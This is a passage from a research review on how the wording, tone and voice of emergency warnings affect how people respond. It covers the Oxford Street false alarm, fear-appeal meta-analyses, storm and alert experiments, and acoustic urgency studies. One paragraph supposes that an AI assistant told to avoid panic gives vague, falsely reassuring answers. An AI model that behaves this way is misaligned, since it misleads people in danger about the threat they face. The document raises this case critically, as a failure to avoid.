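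The fear then spread mainly by sight. Barr and colleagues interviewed 39 people who were there, and only four said they heard "gunshots". For 20 of the 39, the first sign of trouble was other people running. Many hesitated and looked for more evidence before they ran too. Recent attacks made the evidence seem stronger, and 26 of the 39 mentioned those attacks without being asked. Of the 25 who saw police, many took the guns, vests and shouting as proof of a terrorist attack, though seeing the police reassured others.

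Police also gave conflicting instructions. Officers on the street told some people to go indoors and others to leave the area. At 5:07 p.m. the Metropolitan Police posted a message telling people on Oxford Street to go into a building, as police were emptying the department store Selfridges. One person asked online why the police were sending people indoors while putting frightened shoppers out on the street.

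Official information about the danger was vague and slow. The first police post, at 4:56 p.m., said that the station had closed while officers investigated a "customer incident". By then the police had received many reports of gunfire, and soon afterwards the singer Olly Murs told millions of followers to get out of Selfridges because of "gun shots". Transport for London had concluded within minutes that there was no gunman on the platform, but it let the evacuation continue to get the station back under control. The police did not announce until 5:42 p.m. that they had found no evidence of shots, and they ended the operation at 6:04.

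Some of this delay was reasonable. The police received about 600 emergency calls, many from people above ground, and an empty platform did not mean the streets were safe. Better posts might have helped only some of the crowd, since several interviewees had no phone signal. But those who did see the words "customer incident" learned almost nothing from them about the danger, which many already believed was a shooting.

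How much people seemed to panic on Oxford Street varied from place to place. At Bond Street station, camera footage shows people trying to get down a crowded escalator that was moving up. Some pushed, and one person jumped over others. Elsewhere, strangers held hands, helped people who had fallen and shared water in shop basements. Drury, Arias and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Public behaviour in response to perceived hostile threats* that people in emergencies compete only in limited situations, and on Oxford Street the worst competition was in narrow places such as doorways and escalators.

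Even so, people cooperated less than at some real attacks. Barr and colleagues attribute this to people not knowing what the threat was or where it was. Some ran toward Oxford Circus while others ran away from it, and as far as they knew, any stranger might have been an attacker. This fits the social identity account, because people without a shared understanding of the danger had little sense of common fate. But this explanation is an interpretation of one event, based partly on interviews held more than four years later. The researchers also screened out volunteers with high anxiety or depression scores, to protect them, and so may have missed some of the people who suffered most.

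### What this means for tone

Fear of panic is a weak reason to hide or downplay a danger. Crowds usually cooperate, and in most of the British incidents people ran from something they had seen or heard, without waiting for a warning. When officials say little in such cases, people have to judge the danger from rumors and other people's faces. Barr and colleagues recommend telling the public what the threat is, partly because concealing it can damage trust.

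These studies don't show that a more intense message is safe, because none of them compared a calm warning with an alarming one, or a clear one with a vague one, while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can make those comparisons in staged evacuations, and alerts that officials send by mistake show more directly how people react to a frightening message.

The risk of a crush is a reason for officials to be careful, mainly about the instructions they give. If a stadium announcer tells 20,000 people to leave at once, they may block the nearest exit even if everyone behaves politely. Telling each stand which gate to use would spread people out, which a softer voice would not do.

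The same reasoning applies to an AI instructed to "avoid causing panic", because a model could easily follow that instruction by being vague. Suppose someone hiding in a shop at 5:20 p.m. had asked a chat assistant whether there was a gunman on Oxford Street. "There is no confirmed incident, so try not to worry" would have been calm, but falsely reassuring if the reports had been true. A better answer would have been: "Police are responding to reports of gunshots at Oxford Circus and on Oxford Street. They haven't said whether the reports are true. They are asking people to stay inside until they give further directions."

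## Experiments on the wording of threats and instructions

Researchers can compare two wordings of a message about a danger by showing each to a randomly chosen group. Any large difference in how the groups respond probably comes from the wording. Researchers have run hundreds of these experiments, but most concern health, and many used students as participants. Only a few concern tornadoes, hurricanes or phone alerts.

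### Whether more frightening messages persuade more people

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 127 papers, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a message meant to frighten them, and another received a milder message or none. The experimenters then measured attitudes, intentions or behavior, such as whether people planned to stop smoking.

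On average, the frightening messages worked better, with an effect size of 0.29. An effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ from each other. Suppose half the residents east of Mill Road would leave after a mild alert, and willingness to leave follows a bell curve. A shift of 0.29 would raise that share to about 61%, which could save lives but would still leave 39% at home.

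The county needs to know whether a very frightening alert works better than a moderately frightening one, and this average doesn't measure that. When an experiment had several possible comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues used the one with the least fear, preferably one that saw no message. Some of the 0.29 may therefore come from receiving any message about the danger, and the county will send one in any case.

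Only 21 samples allowed a comparison between very frightening and moderately frightening messages, and the average difference was −0.05, close to zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues take this to mean that fear stops helping beyond a moderate level but does no harm. They may be right that it stops helping, but the data are too limited to rule out harm. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of averages that fit the data, runs from −0.34 to 0.24. If half the residents would leave after a moderately frightening alert, between 37% and 59% might leave after a very frightening one.

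Experimenters measured fear in only 71 of the 248 samples. In those 71, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation but improved attitudes, intentions and behavior by only 0.30 standard deviations. A very frightening message may therefore be only slightly persuasive. Some gap is to be expected, since it is probably easier to change how afraid people say they are than to change a habit.

Some kinds of messages had larger effects than others:

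| Feature of the message | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Includes efficacy information | 0.43 |
| Has no efficacy information | 0.21 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 |
| Stresses how bad the threat is and that it could happen to the reader | 0.39 |
| Stresses only how bad the threat is | 0.23 |
| Uses the word "death" (effect on the same day) | 0.16 |
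| Doesn't use the word "death" (effect on the same day) | 0.34 |

Evacuating is a one-time action, so fear might help more in a flood than in a campaign to get people to exercise. The figures also suggest that an alert should say both how deep the water will be and whose streets it will reach. The confidence intervals for messages with and without "death" overlap slightly, so Tannenbaum and colleagues count this as no difference. But a county that wants people out by 4 a.m. needs a same-day response and has some reason to avoid the word "death" until someone tests it directly.

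All of these comparisons are between different experiments. The experiments that recommended a one-time action, for example, may also have differed from the others in topic or audience, so the table can't show what caused the gaps.

### What efficacy information adds

Witte's model predicts that fear will backfire on people who feel helpless. Across the 154 samples whose messages had no efficacy information, it didn't, since the average effect was still positive. But some experiments in the same collection tested frightening messages under both low and high efficacy, and their results look more like Witte's prediction. Here are four of them:

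| Topic | People | Effect of fear, low efficacy | Effect of fear, high efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 555 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Breast self-examination | 110 | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Preventing HIV | 60 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Seeking help for bulimia | 44 | −0.60 | 1.40 |

Fear didn't help in any of the four experiments when efficacy was low. Only the smoking experiment was large, and the effect there was close to zero, so it doesn't show that fear backfires.

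Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and efficacy changed behavior only when threat was high (0.71). Such a test can distinguish Witte's model from its rivals, and the result favors Witte's. It suggests that news of a dry road would have little effect on residents who don't expect the flood to reach them, and that describing the water would have little effect on residents who think they can't get out. But with only six experiments, one or two new ones could change the averages noticeably.

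Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people to test whether frightening messages have more effect when they say that the recommended action works (response efficacy) or that people are able to do it (self-efficacy). They counted only effects on intentions and behavior. The average effect was 0.35 when messages said that the action works and 0.18 when they didn't. Saying that people were able to do it made no clear difference (0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without).

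This points to a gap in the river town's alert. Even the fullest version, which includes the drive time and a number to call for a ride, leaves out that the high school will stay dry. Adding "The school is on high ground." would take 29 characters.

However, the county shouldn't cut the phone number for rides to make space. Only one of the 84 papers varied self-efficacy information on its own, so Bigsby and Albarracín had very little direct evidence about it. Some of the self-efficacy statements only offered encouragement, such as telling people with bulimia that asking for help would be easy. A ride, by contrast, makes it possible for a resident without a car to leave.

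Bigsby and Albarracín also measured how much efficacy information adds to a message that is already frightening. In 19 comparisons involving 2,166 people, it increased intentions and behavior with an effect size of 0.79, more than twice the average effect of fear. But some of the comparison messages told people that the recommended action was difficult or ineffective. A county wouldn't send such a message, so the gain over leaving efficacy information out is probably smaller.

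### Why the reviews disagree

The reviews reach different conclusions partly because they define success differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues included changes in attitude, whereas Peters and colleagues required a change in behavior. A resident who comes to favor evacuation but stays home could count as a success in the first review but not in the second.

"Low efficacy" also has more than one meaning. For Tannenbaum and colleagues, the weaker messages were those without an efficacy statement, which left people to rely on what they already knew. Some experiments created low efficacy by discouraging people. One HIV message warned that people could become infected even while using a condom. Similarly, an alert that called the road to the high school dangerous would probably do more harm than one that didn't mention the road. These different meanings may explain why leaving out efficacy information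 seems fairly harmless in one analysis, while low efficacy cancels the effect of fear in another.

The two larger reviews have similar averages, 0.29 and 0.31, but they are largely analyses of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be. Albarracín worked on both, and the search for the second added only 15 comparisons to those from the first.

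Neither average includes trust in the sender or defensive reactions. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* did examine defensive reactions and found most of them when strong fear came with little efficacy information. A frightening message could therefore persuade more people on average but turn others against the county, which will need to warn them again. Critics and defenders of fear appeals now largely agree that frightening people who feel unable to act has a small effect at best, but they still disagree about whether it does nothing or makes matters worse.

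The inverted U, in which persuasion rises and then falls as fear increases, may also deserve another look. Bigsby and Albarracín cite newer experiments that found this pattern by following changes within the same person, whereas comparisons between groups tend to show that more fear persuades more people. Few studies have used the within-person method so far. If the pattern holds, it could matter more for a chat assistant, which may send one frightened person several messages in a row, than for a county that sends a single alert.

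### Tornado warnings that name the consequences

Most health messages give people days or weeks to act, but a tornado warning may give them minutes. The US National Weather Service began experimentally adding descriptions of the likely damage to some of its warnings. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues then surveyed people in tornado-prone parts of the country twice for *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings* (2015). Each person read a randomly chosen warning and said how they would respond.

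Up to a point, people who read about worse damage were more likely to choose protective action. Beyond that point the likelihood stopped rising, but the choice of action changed. Fewer people said they would shelter in place, and more said they would leave home for somewhere they thought was safer. Ripberger and colleagues warn that leaving may increase the danger in some severe storms.

A study that counted only how many people took action would have missed this. People who drive away because they no longer trust their house to protect them may not be panicking, but they aren't following a warning to shelter. In the river town, where the county wants people to leave, the same frightening description might help. How intense a warning should be therefore depends on what people need to do. When they need to stay put, the writer could follow a description of severe damage with "Stay inside.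 Do not drive." It would be worth testing whether this keeps people from leaving.

Milder versions of this wording may help people shelter. Casteel (2017) reports in *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings on Shelter in Place* that warnings describing a tornado's impact led to more decisions to shelter than standard warnings did. This is consistent with Ripberger and colleagues' finding that people shifted from sheltering to leaving only at the higher levels of predicted damage.

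The impact of a storm may also be easier to picture than its measurements. *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions* describes a 2015 survey in which 1,364 New Zealanders read about an imaginary windstorm. Half read what the wind might do, and half read only that it would exceed a certain speed. The version describing impacts seemed to have more influence on how people perceived the storm, perhaps because few people know what a wind of 130 kilometers an hour does to a roof.

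### Frightening hurricane messages

Naming a storm's consequences both informs and frightens people, so it is hard to tell which effect changed their responses. In *Is storm surge scary?*, Morss and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two. They surveyed 1,716 people in coastal areas that Hurricane Sandy had affected, and gave each person a random combination of messages about an imaginary hurricane. Some messages described the hazard, some described its impacts and some were written to frighten.

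Messages in related experiments vary in tone. One in a study by Morss, Demuth and Lazrus (2016) told people to expect a storm surge (seawater that a storm pushes ashore) of at least 4 feet along the coast. Another, used by Demuth, Morss and colleagues, called the surge "extremely violent, destructive, and deadly". Only the first gives a depth that people can compare with the height of their front door.

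Based on the 2018 study, New York Sea Grant, a coastal research and education program, warns that some people may deal with their fear by discounting the message's legitimacy. Witte would call this response fear control.

New York Sea Grant suggests that worry may motivate some people better than fear, possibly because worried people keep thinking about the storm, while very frightened people try to stop thinking about it. If so, an alert writer should probably give the height of the water and leave out the word "violent".

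The 2016 study, whose messages described a hurricane approaching the Miami area, also reached a mixed conclusion. Messages about extreme impacts might help motivate people to protect themselves but could also have unintended effects. Messages that gave probabilities, such as a 55% chance that the eye of the storm would come ashore in the county, could have unintended effects too. People's experience and worldview also influenced how they responded.

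Therefore, no single wording is likely to suit everyone who receives a broadcast. A chat assistant could adjust its tone to each person, but only if it knew how that person reacts to warnings.

### Naming the danger, and saying when it is over

Phone alerts often leave out information about the hazard itself. *The impact of hazard naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2025) reports an experiment in which 579 residents of Sacramento, California, read alerts about a wildfire, a dam failure or a civil disturbance. Some of the alerts named the hazard and its signs, and others didn't.

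For all three hazards, naming the danger improved people's understanding and their opinion of the organization that sent the alert. For wildfires, where people thought the recommended actions were difficult, it also made them more confident that they could make decisions and act.

Leaving out "dam failure" to avoid alarming people may therefore make the alert harder to understand and the sender less popular. The wildfire result is more surprising, because threat information made people feel more capable. Perhaps knowing that the danger is a fire helps them picture what they will have to do.

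The sender also has to decide what to say when the danger has passed. *Are we safe yet?* (2025) tested this with 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, in scenarios about an earthquake, a bomb threat and a wildfire. After the first alert, one group received nothing more, another received a message about the alert itself, such as that it had expired, and a third was told that the danger was over and what they could now do.

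For the river town, the second kind of message might be "The flood alert has expired." This is ambiguous, because an alert can expire while water is still in the street. The third kind might be "The river is back below flood level. Streets east of Mill Road are open. You can go home."

People who received a follow-up message were less afraid and less angry than those who received none. They also found the messages easier to understand and act on, and rated the sender as more credible and transparent. Saying that the danger was over worked better on many of these measures than saying that the alert had ended, and most people preferred that wording.

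The county can reduce fear without weakening its warning by stating the danger plainly at 2 a.m. and sending an all-clear when the water has gone down. Agencies rarely do this now. An AI system could draft both messages together, but someone would still have to check the river before sending the second, since telling people too early that they can go home would be false reassurance.

The experiment can't show whether a follow-up makes people more likely to respond to the next flood. Participants rated the sender after an imaginary emergency, and many may simply have liked learning how the story ended.

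### Threats and pressure during the COVID-19 pandemic

Two large experiments tested wording on people living through a real emergency. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety with little-to-no concomitant benefits* (Dorison, Lerner and colleagues, 2022) reported a study of 15,929 people in 84 countries. Some read that they could endanger themselves and others if they didn't follow certain precautions, while others read that they could protect themselves and others if they did.

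The first version, known as *loss framing*, made people more anxious but had little or no effect on what they intended to do, which policies they supported or whether they looked for more information. Both versions recommended the same precautions, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of tone.

The result may not carry over to a flood. The difference in wording was slight, and many participants had probably decided about the precautions long before, whereas a resident who has just woken up hasn't yet decided whether to leave. But the experiment shows that a writer can make people more anxious without getting them to do anything more, and anxiety harms people when an emergency lasts for months.

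Legate and colleagues (2022), in *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested pressure instead of fear in a study of 25,718 people in 89 countries. One group received a message that supported their autonomy by encouraging them to reflect and make their own choice about keeping their distance from others. Another received a *controlling* message, which was restrictive and used shame. A third group received no message.

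The controlling message made people more likely to attribute their distancing to guilt, shame or fear of what others would think. People who read the supportive message felt less defiant than those who read the controlling one, but the controlling message didn't make people more defiant than no message did. Neither message changed how much distancing people intended to do.

A short, direct instruction such as "Leave now" can be firm without shaming anyone, so these results are not a reason to soften it. "Only a selfish person would make firefighters come back for them" is much closer to the controlling message. Developers who tell an AI speaker to avoid controlling language should make this distinction explicit, or the system might weaken its instructions too.

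### Intentions and actions

Most of these experiments measured what people said they would do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behavior. In that study, people saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a frightening message, and both groups were equally likely to get vaccinated.

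The participants in the weather and alert experiments were also reading about imaginary emergencies, and most of them were presumably calm. Someone who ticks "I would evacuate" doesn't have to wake a child or leave a dog behind, so surveys may overstate how many people will leave. They could also make strong wording look worse than it is, because a message that seems exaggerated to a calm reader might seem right to someone whose street is flooding. These errors may affect some wordings more than others, so the message that does better in a survey could do worse in a real flood.

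In *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment during real weather. They sent wind warnings to users of a Swiss weather app and collected their responses in real time. Some warnings described only the wind, and others also described its likely impacts. Earlier studies had found that describing impacts led more people to act, but it did not in this experiment. People responded more when they received the warning closer to the storm.

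Weyrich and colleagues suggest that fear of an imminent threat was an important motive, and that extra facts about impacts matter less once people feel that fear. This is plausible, but a storm an hour away is also more certain than one expected tomorrow, and people have less reason to put off preparing for it. Either explanation would make "by 4 a.m." important in the river town's alert. People usually have to do less in response to a wind warning than a flood warning, since bringing in garden furniture is much easier than leaving home at night.

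## Staged evacuations and listening tests

To test whether people follow emergency instructions, researchers have set off alarms in a working metro station and sent students through a decontamination shower in a car park. In both cases they mainly varied how much they explained. Other researchers kept the words the same and varied the voice, which isolates tone much better. But their listeners mostly sat in a laboratory and gave ratings, so we know more about how urgent a voice sounds than about how it affects what people do.

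### Five evacuations of Monument station

Proulx and Sime (1991), in *To Prevent "Panic" in an Underground Emergency*, staged five unannounced evacuations of Monument, an underground metro station in Newcastle, England, each using a different way of getting passengers to leave. The times below are in minutes and seconds.

| What told passengers to leave | People on the concourse began to move | People at the foot of the escalator began to move | Station empty |
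|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm bell only | 8:15 | 9:00 | Not empty when the exercise ended at 14:47 |
| Two members of staff | 2:15 | 3:00 | 8:00 |
| Brief announcement | 1:15 | 7:40 | 10:30 |
| Staff and announcements | 1:15 | 1:30 | 6:45 |
| Announcement explaining what had happened, where, and which way to go | 1:30 | 1:00 | 5:45 |

The bell gave people no information, and they stayed where they were for more than eight minutes. After the brief announcement, people on the concourse began to move in little more than a minute, but those at the foot of the escalator took six times as long, although they heard the same words in the same voice. Perhaps the people upstairs could see a way out, while those below had to decide whether to go up toward whatever had happened. The full announcement settled that question for those below, and some left by train.

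The full announcement also gave the most information about the danger, and the station emptied faster with it than with any other method. But Proulx and Sime tried each method only once. A different crowd could easily account for the one-minute gap between the two fastest evacuations, though probably not for the nine-minute gap between the full announcement and the bell. The study also varied what the announcements said but not how the announcer sounded, so the results support explaining the danger but can't show whether to do so calmly.

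London's current wording is closer to the brief announcement. According to Transport for London's guide *Emergency evacuation on the Tube*, the usual message includes the phrases "a reported emergency" and "please leave the station immediately". Staff will add the safest route if necessary. Passengers below ground at Monument seem to have needed to be told the route.

### Explaining a decontamination shower

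After a chemical release, firefighters may ask a crowd of strangers to undress and wash in a tent. Carter, Drury and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Responder Communication Improves Efficiency and Psychological Outcomes*, tested how best to ask. In the study, 111 students imagined a release in a lecture theater, waited 20 minutes in a car park and then went through a real fire service shower unit in swimwear, usually in groups of ten.

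One group of students heard regular loudspeaker messages about why they needed to wash, what the firefighters were doing and what to do at each stage. A second group was meant to get the practical instructions without the reasons, as is standard practice. A third got only basic instructions.

| Result | Explained (42 people) | Standard practice (32) | Brief (37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per group | 10:48 | 14:50 | 11:50 |
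| Gap between fastest and slowest group | 1:30 | 6:30 | 11:18 |
| Said they felt confused | 12% | 38% | 24% |
| Said poor communication made them nervous | 0% | 38% | 21% |
| Legitimacy of responders, before and after (1 to 7) | 6.15, then 6.41 | 6.16, then 5.01 | 5.73, then 4.85 |

The ideal time was 9:30, since people who rush may not get clean. One group in the brief condition finished in 8:30, and Carter and colleagues doubt that it washed properly. Observers who watched the video saw significantly more disobedience and confusion in the brief condition than in either of the others.

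Legitimacy here means how fairly and respectfully people thought the firefighters treated them, which is close to trust. The explanation raised it by about a quarter of a point, while the other two approaches lowered it by about a point. The students thought well of the firefighters from the start, so explaining may have helped mainly by preserving that goodwill.

Students who heard the explanations expected to be less anxious in a real incident after the exercise than before it, with the average falling from 5.91 to 5.11 on the same scale. This fits Witte's model, because the messages gave people a reason to wash and told them how to do it.

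The experiment has several weaknesses. Firefighters in the explained condition had orders to be as helpful and communicative as possible, so those students got both more information and a warmer manner, and we can't separate the effects of the two. The brief condition came first and the explained one last, which gave the firefighters time to practice. The students picked their own time slots, although they didn't know what each slot involved. Because people moved in groups, the researchers could not test whether the differences in time were larger than chance would produce.

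The standard practice condition also went wrong because the firefighters weren't sure how much they could say and said less than planned. The students rated their communication no better than in the brief condition. The experiment therefore compares a full explanation with two poor ones, so it can't show whether good instructions would have been enough without the reasons.

One concern about the earlier wording experiments was that people might say they would act and then not do it. In this exercise, a survey alone would have missed a difference that was visible on camera. The three sets of students did not differ reliably in how willing they said they would be to comply in a real incident, perhaps because nearly everyone gave a high rating. They rated the anxiety they felt during the exercise at 3.24 and the anxiety they would expect in a real incident at 5.50. A real incident would be worse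 than an exercise, but Carter and colleagues suspect that people can't easily imagine how anxious they would be.

### What makes a voice sound urgent

Neither experiment tested the voice on its own. *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings* (Weedon, Hellier and colleagues, 2000) did, using warning words spoken in an urgent style, a non-urgent style and a monotone. Listeners rated the styles differently. The study then measured how the recordings differed acoustically and reproduced those differences in synthetic speech. Changing a few acoustic settings was enough for listeners to hear the predicted changes in urgency. *Urgent voice synthesis to encourage evacuation during disasters using Style-Bert-VITS2* (Yokota) has since used a modern speech model to generate evacuation calls at several levels of urgency.

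*Acoustic features correlated to perceived urgency in evacuation announcements* (Kobayashi, Hamada and Akagi, 2022) is the most informative study of real voices. On November 22, 2016, an earthquake off Fukushima led to a tsunami warning, and announcers on several Japanese television channels told people to flee. The researchers picked 57 calls by 14 announcers from 16 hours of recordings. The calls had similar content, such as "Get away now", but very different delivery.

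Fifty listeners, ten from each decade of age from the twenties to the sixties, heard all 57 calls. For each one, they answered whether they would follow the instruction and how dangerous the situation sounded. The researchers counted how many people gave the strongest answer to each question. The calls that more people found very dangerous-sounding were generally the ones that more people said they would obey, with a correlation of 0.74 between the two counts, where 1 would be perfect.

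This strong relationship doesn't prove that sounding dangerous persuades people. The same listeners answered both questions about the same clip, so a general liking for a voice could have raised both answers. In a second test, calls that scored high on urgency also tended to score high on clarity, with a correlation of 0.76, so some listeners may have been willing to obey an announcer because they could easily make out the words. All the listeners also knew that no wave was coming.

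### Swapping the pitch of one call into another

To find out which part of the voice conveyed urgency, Kobayashi and colleagues chose five calls in which one male announcer said the same sentence, in tones ranging from relatively calm to very urgent. Software then separated each recording into its timing, its pitch (F0) and its *spectrum*, which is how the sound energy is spread across low and high frequencies. In this study, the spectrum also included the power of the voice.

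The researchers then built hybrid calls to test how much each feature contributed to urgency. For example, they gave the calm call the pitch of the most urgent one but kept the calm call's spectrum. The closer this hybrid came to sounding as urgent as the urgent call, the more pitch contributed. They made the same swaps with timing and spectrum, and also gave the urgent call the features of calmer ones. As a check, they replaced all three features at once, and the result sounded as urgent as the call it imitated, so the software had not distorted the impression.

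Ten listeners in their early twenties scored the urgency of the hybrids against the calmest call, which counted as 100, so a call that sounded twice as urgent would get 200. Replacing the pitch changed the scores about as much as replacing everything, while replacing only the timing or only the spectrum changed them much less. When 28 people rated the same recordings on pairs of adjectives, pitch affected the ratings for every adjective connected with urgency, including "tense". Timing mostly affected whether the voice seemed fast or busy.

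A third test separated the average pitch of a sentence from how much the pitch varied within it. On its own, each had a weak effect on urgency, so a voice designer who only raises the pitch of the whole sentence can expect just part of the benefit.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that pitch works because fear tightens the muscles around the vocal cords, which changes the voice's pitch, and people learn from everyday life what that sounds like. They acknowledge that there is little research on how the body's arousal changes speech. Japanese speakers may also listen for pitch more closely than English speakers do, because some Japanese words are distinguished by pitch.

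Each pitch hybrid also had the timing of the other call, because the software had to stretch or shorten the sounds to match before it could transfer the pitch. Timing had little effect by itself, but it might have strengthened the effect of pitch.

### Why another team found that speed matters most

Ogasawara, Ofuji and Harada (2016), Japanese researchers at other universities, reached a different answer in *Appropriateness of acoustic characteristics on perception of disaster warnings*. They recorded a woman and a man reading short warnings, such as "A big tsunami is coming. Please evacuate immediately." The researchers then used software to make each recording 20% faster or slower and 20% higher or lower in pitch, and 87 people rated the results from 1 to 5.

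Speed had the largest effect. The team's later journal article, *Verbal disaster warnings and perceived intelligibility, reliability, and urgency* (Ofuji and Ogasawara, 2018), reports that speaking 20% faster raised the average urgency rating from 3.2 to 4.0. Speed accounted for up to 39% of the variation in urgency ratings. Raising the pitch also raised perceived urgency, but by less.

| | Kobayashi and colleagues | Ogasawara and colleagues |
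|---|---|---|
| Voices | One television announcer during a real tsunami warning | A woman and a man reading in a recording booth |
| Changes in speed | Only as much as the announcer varied | 20% slower to 20% faster |
| Changes in pitch | The whole rise and fall of another call | The whole recording higher or lower |
| Listeners | 10 in the main urgency test | 87 |
| Setting | Headphones in a soundproof room | Loudspeakers in a classroom or laboratory |
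| Strongest cue | Pitch | Speed |

Differences in design explain much of the disagreement. Ogasawara and colleagues' fast version was one and a half times as fast as their slow one. The five television calls differed little in speed, since trained announcers stay within the range that people can follow, so speed was unlikely to affect the results. The designs differed in the opposite way on pitch, because moving a whole recording up by a fixed amount resembles the change in average pitch that had only a weak effect in Kobayashi and colleagues' third test.

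Both findings can therefore be right. Professionals seem to use pitch to make a call more urgent while keeping it clear, and speed is a strong cue of urgency when someone can increase it freely. This matters for AI speakers because a synthetic voice isn't limited by vocal cords, and a developer could easily set it to a speed that no announcer would use.

But listeners found the warnings most intelligible and most reliable at normal speed and pitch. In the river town, a hurried voice might convince people that the flood is serious but make them less sure of the message.

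### A calm or an urgent voice agent

Listeners in the studies above heard a warning and then filled in a form. Another experiment put 30 people in an online game in which a building was on fire and a voice agent, sounding either calm or urgent, told them how to get out. Players who heard the urgent voice reported more *cognitive trust*, or trust based on the agent's perceived competence and reliability, and thought the voice suited the emergency better.

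The game also recorded how long each player took to escape. The researchers highlight the urgent voice's benefits for trust and suitability, but they don't claim that it got people out faster. With only 30 players, they could have missed a modest difference in time. The experiment gives reason to think that a calm voice can somewhat reduce trust in an AI speaker during a fire, but it is not evidence that an urgent voice saves lives.

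This seems to conflict with Ofuji and Ogasawara's result, in which a normal voice was the most reliable. But one team asked about a message and the other about an agent that had just guided the player. The situation probably mattered too. Nothing in a classroom calls for a raised voice, but in a burning building, even a simulated one, a relaxed voice may suggest that the speaker hasn't grasped what is happening. If so, people judge the tone against the danger they can perceive. A resident who looks out at a dry street at 2 a.m. is in a situation more like the classroom than the fire, so a warning in an urgent voice would need to include the reason for the urgency.

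### Being understood through noise and echo

An urgent announcement does little good if people can't make out where to go. In *Effects of urgent speech and preceding sounds on speech intelligibility*, Hodoshima simulated a noisy railway station with a two-second echo. Eighteen young people heard a woman announce a fire and tell them where to evacuate. The word for the place was unfamiliar, so that they couldn't guess it. They wrote down more of the word correctly when she spoke urgently than when she spoke normally, although all the recordings had the same overall loudness.

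Hodoshima found that sentences spoken in an urgent tone were clearer, and suggests that their rise in pitch, measured at about 36 Hz, was one reason. This result favors an urgent tone, but it comes from one trained speaker and young listeners with normal hearing.

Hearing ocean waves before the announcement helped people understand it, but hearing a siren did not. Hodoshima made the wave sound by rolling red beans on an upturned umbrella. People may have listened harder because such a peaceful sound was odd before news of a fire. This evidence does not justify replacing sirens with waves, since sirens also have to wake people.

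Older listeners have more trouble with fast speech. In *Combined Effects of Speech Features and Sound Fields*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) played Mandarin alarms to 30 people aged 60 or over and to a comparison group of students. They varied the alarm's speed, echo length and loudness relative to hospital noise. After hearing each alarm twice, people repeated its key facts, such as where the fire was and which exit to use.

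| Speed | Key facts that older listeners repeated correctly | Urgency (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (3.2 syllables per second) | 64% | 0.07 |
| Normal (4.0) | 57% | 0.31 |
| Fast (4.8) | Below 50% | 0.20 |

Faster speech sounded more urgent to the students but not to the older listeners, who also missed facts they would need. Fast speech sounded slightly less urgent to the older group than normal speech, but the difference was too small to be reliable, so the safer conclusion is that speeding up did not add urgency for them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people can't easily feel the urgency of something they are struggling to follow. Their results give this some support, because faster speech did sound more urgent to older people in the room with the shortest echo.

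Echo hurt recall more than fast speech did. Older people repeated 71% of the key facts when the echo lasted half a second, but only 36% when it lasted two seconds. An alarm 5 decibels louder than the background noise conveyed 58% of the facts, compared with 44% when the two were equally loud, and raising the margin to 10 decibels made the alarm sound more urgent. On a noisy street, raising the volume or using a better loudspeaker is therefore probably wiser than speeding up the voice.

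These figures may be optimistic for the oldest residents. The older group had an average age of 63, and none had more than mild hearing loss. Participants were also sitting still and listening for the alarm. Someone in their eighties, half asleep behind a closed window, would probably catch less. Missing a single word can also reverse an instruction, as when someone doesn't hear the "not" in "Do not use the elevator."

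The two intelligibility studies disagree less than they seem to. Hodoshima's speaker tried to sound urgent, changing her pitch and probably much else about her delivery, whereas Ma and colleagues used software to speed up a recording. A voice can therefore be urgent without being hurried, which is roughly what Kobayashi and colleagues found in the television announcer.

For a flood with two hours' notice, there is no reason to rush the announcement. The sample alert's two main sentences, from "The river will flood" to "Hill Street", have 23 syllables. They would take about seven seconds at Ma and colleagues' slow speed and about five at the fast speed. A county with a loudspeaker van could use the slow speed, raise the pitch and then repeat the whole message.

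The earthquake warning that the US Geological Survey wants phones to read aloud is a harder case. Its 16 syllables would take five seconds at the slow speed and a little over three at the fast one, and people may need that time to get under a table. If several phones in a room spoke slightly out of sync, they might also blur the words, much as an echo does. None of these experiments tested that effect, and older people would be the most likely to miss the words.

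## Real broadcasts and what people did next

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, has used both a calm voice and an urgent one to warn people in real danger. In March 2011 its announcers politely asked viewers to leave the coast, and on New Year's Day 2024 an announcer nearly shouted at them to get away. These broadcasts avoid the main weakness of the listening tests, in which everyone knew that no tsunami was coming. But people were not randomly assigned to hear one voice or the other, and much besides the announcers' tone differed between the two earthquakes.

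### The calm announcements of March 2011

The earthquake struck off northeastern Japan at 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011. *災害時の「呼びかけ」をめぐって* (Sugai, 2023), a lecture on disaster announcements given by a member of NHK's Sapporo station, describes what viewers heard. At about 2:48 the announcers asked people to act calmly and to deal with any flames once the shaking stopped. From about 2:49 they read out the tsunami warnings, told people to stay away from the coast and river mouths, and asked them to evacuate quickly to high ground. They repeated the call to evacuate 21 times in about half an hour.

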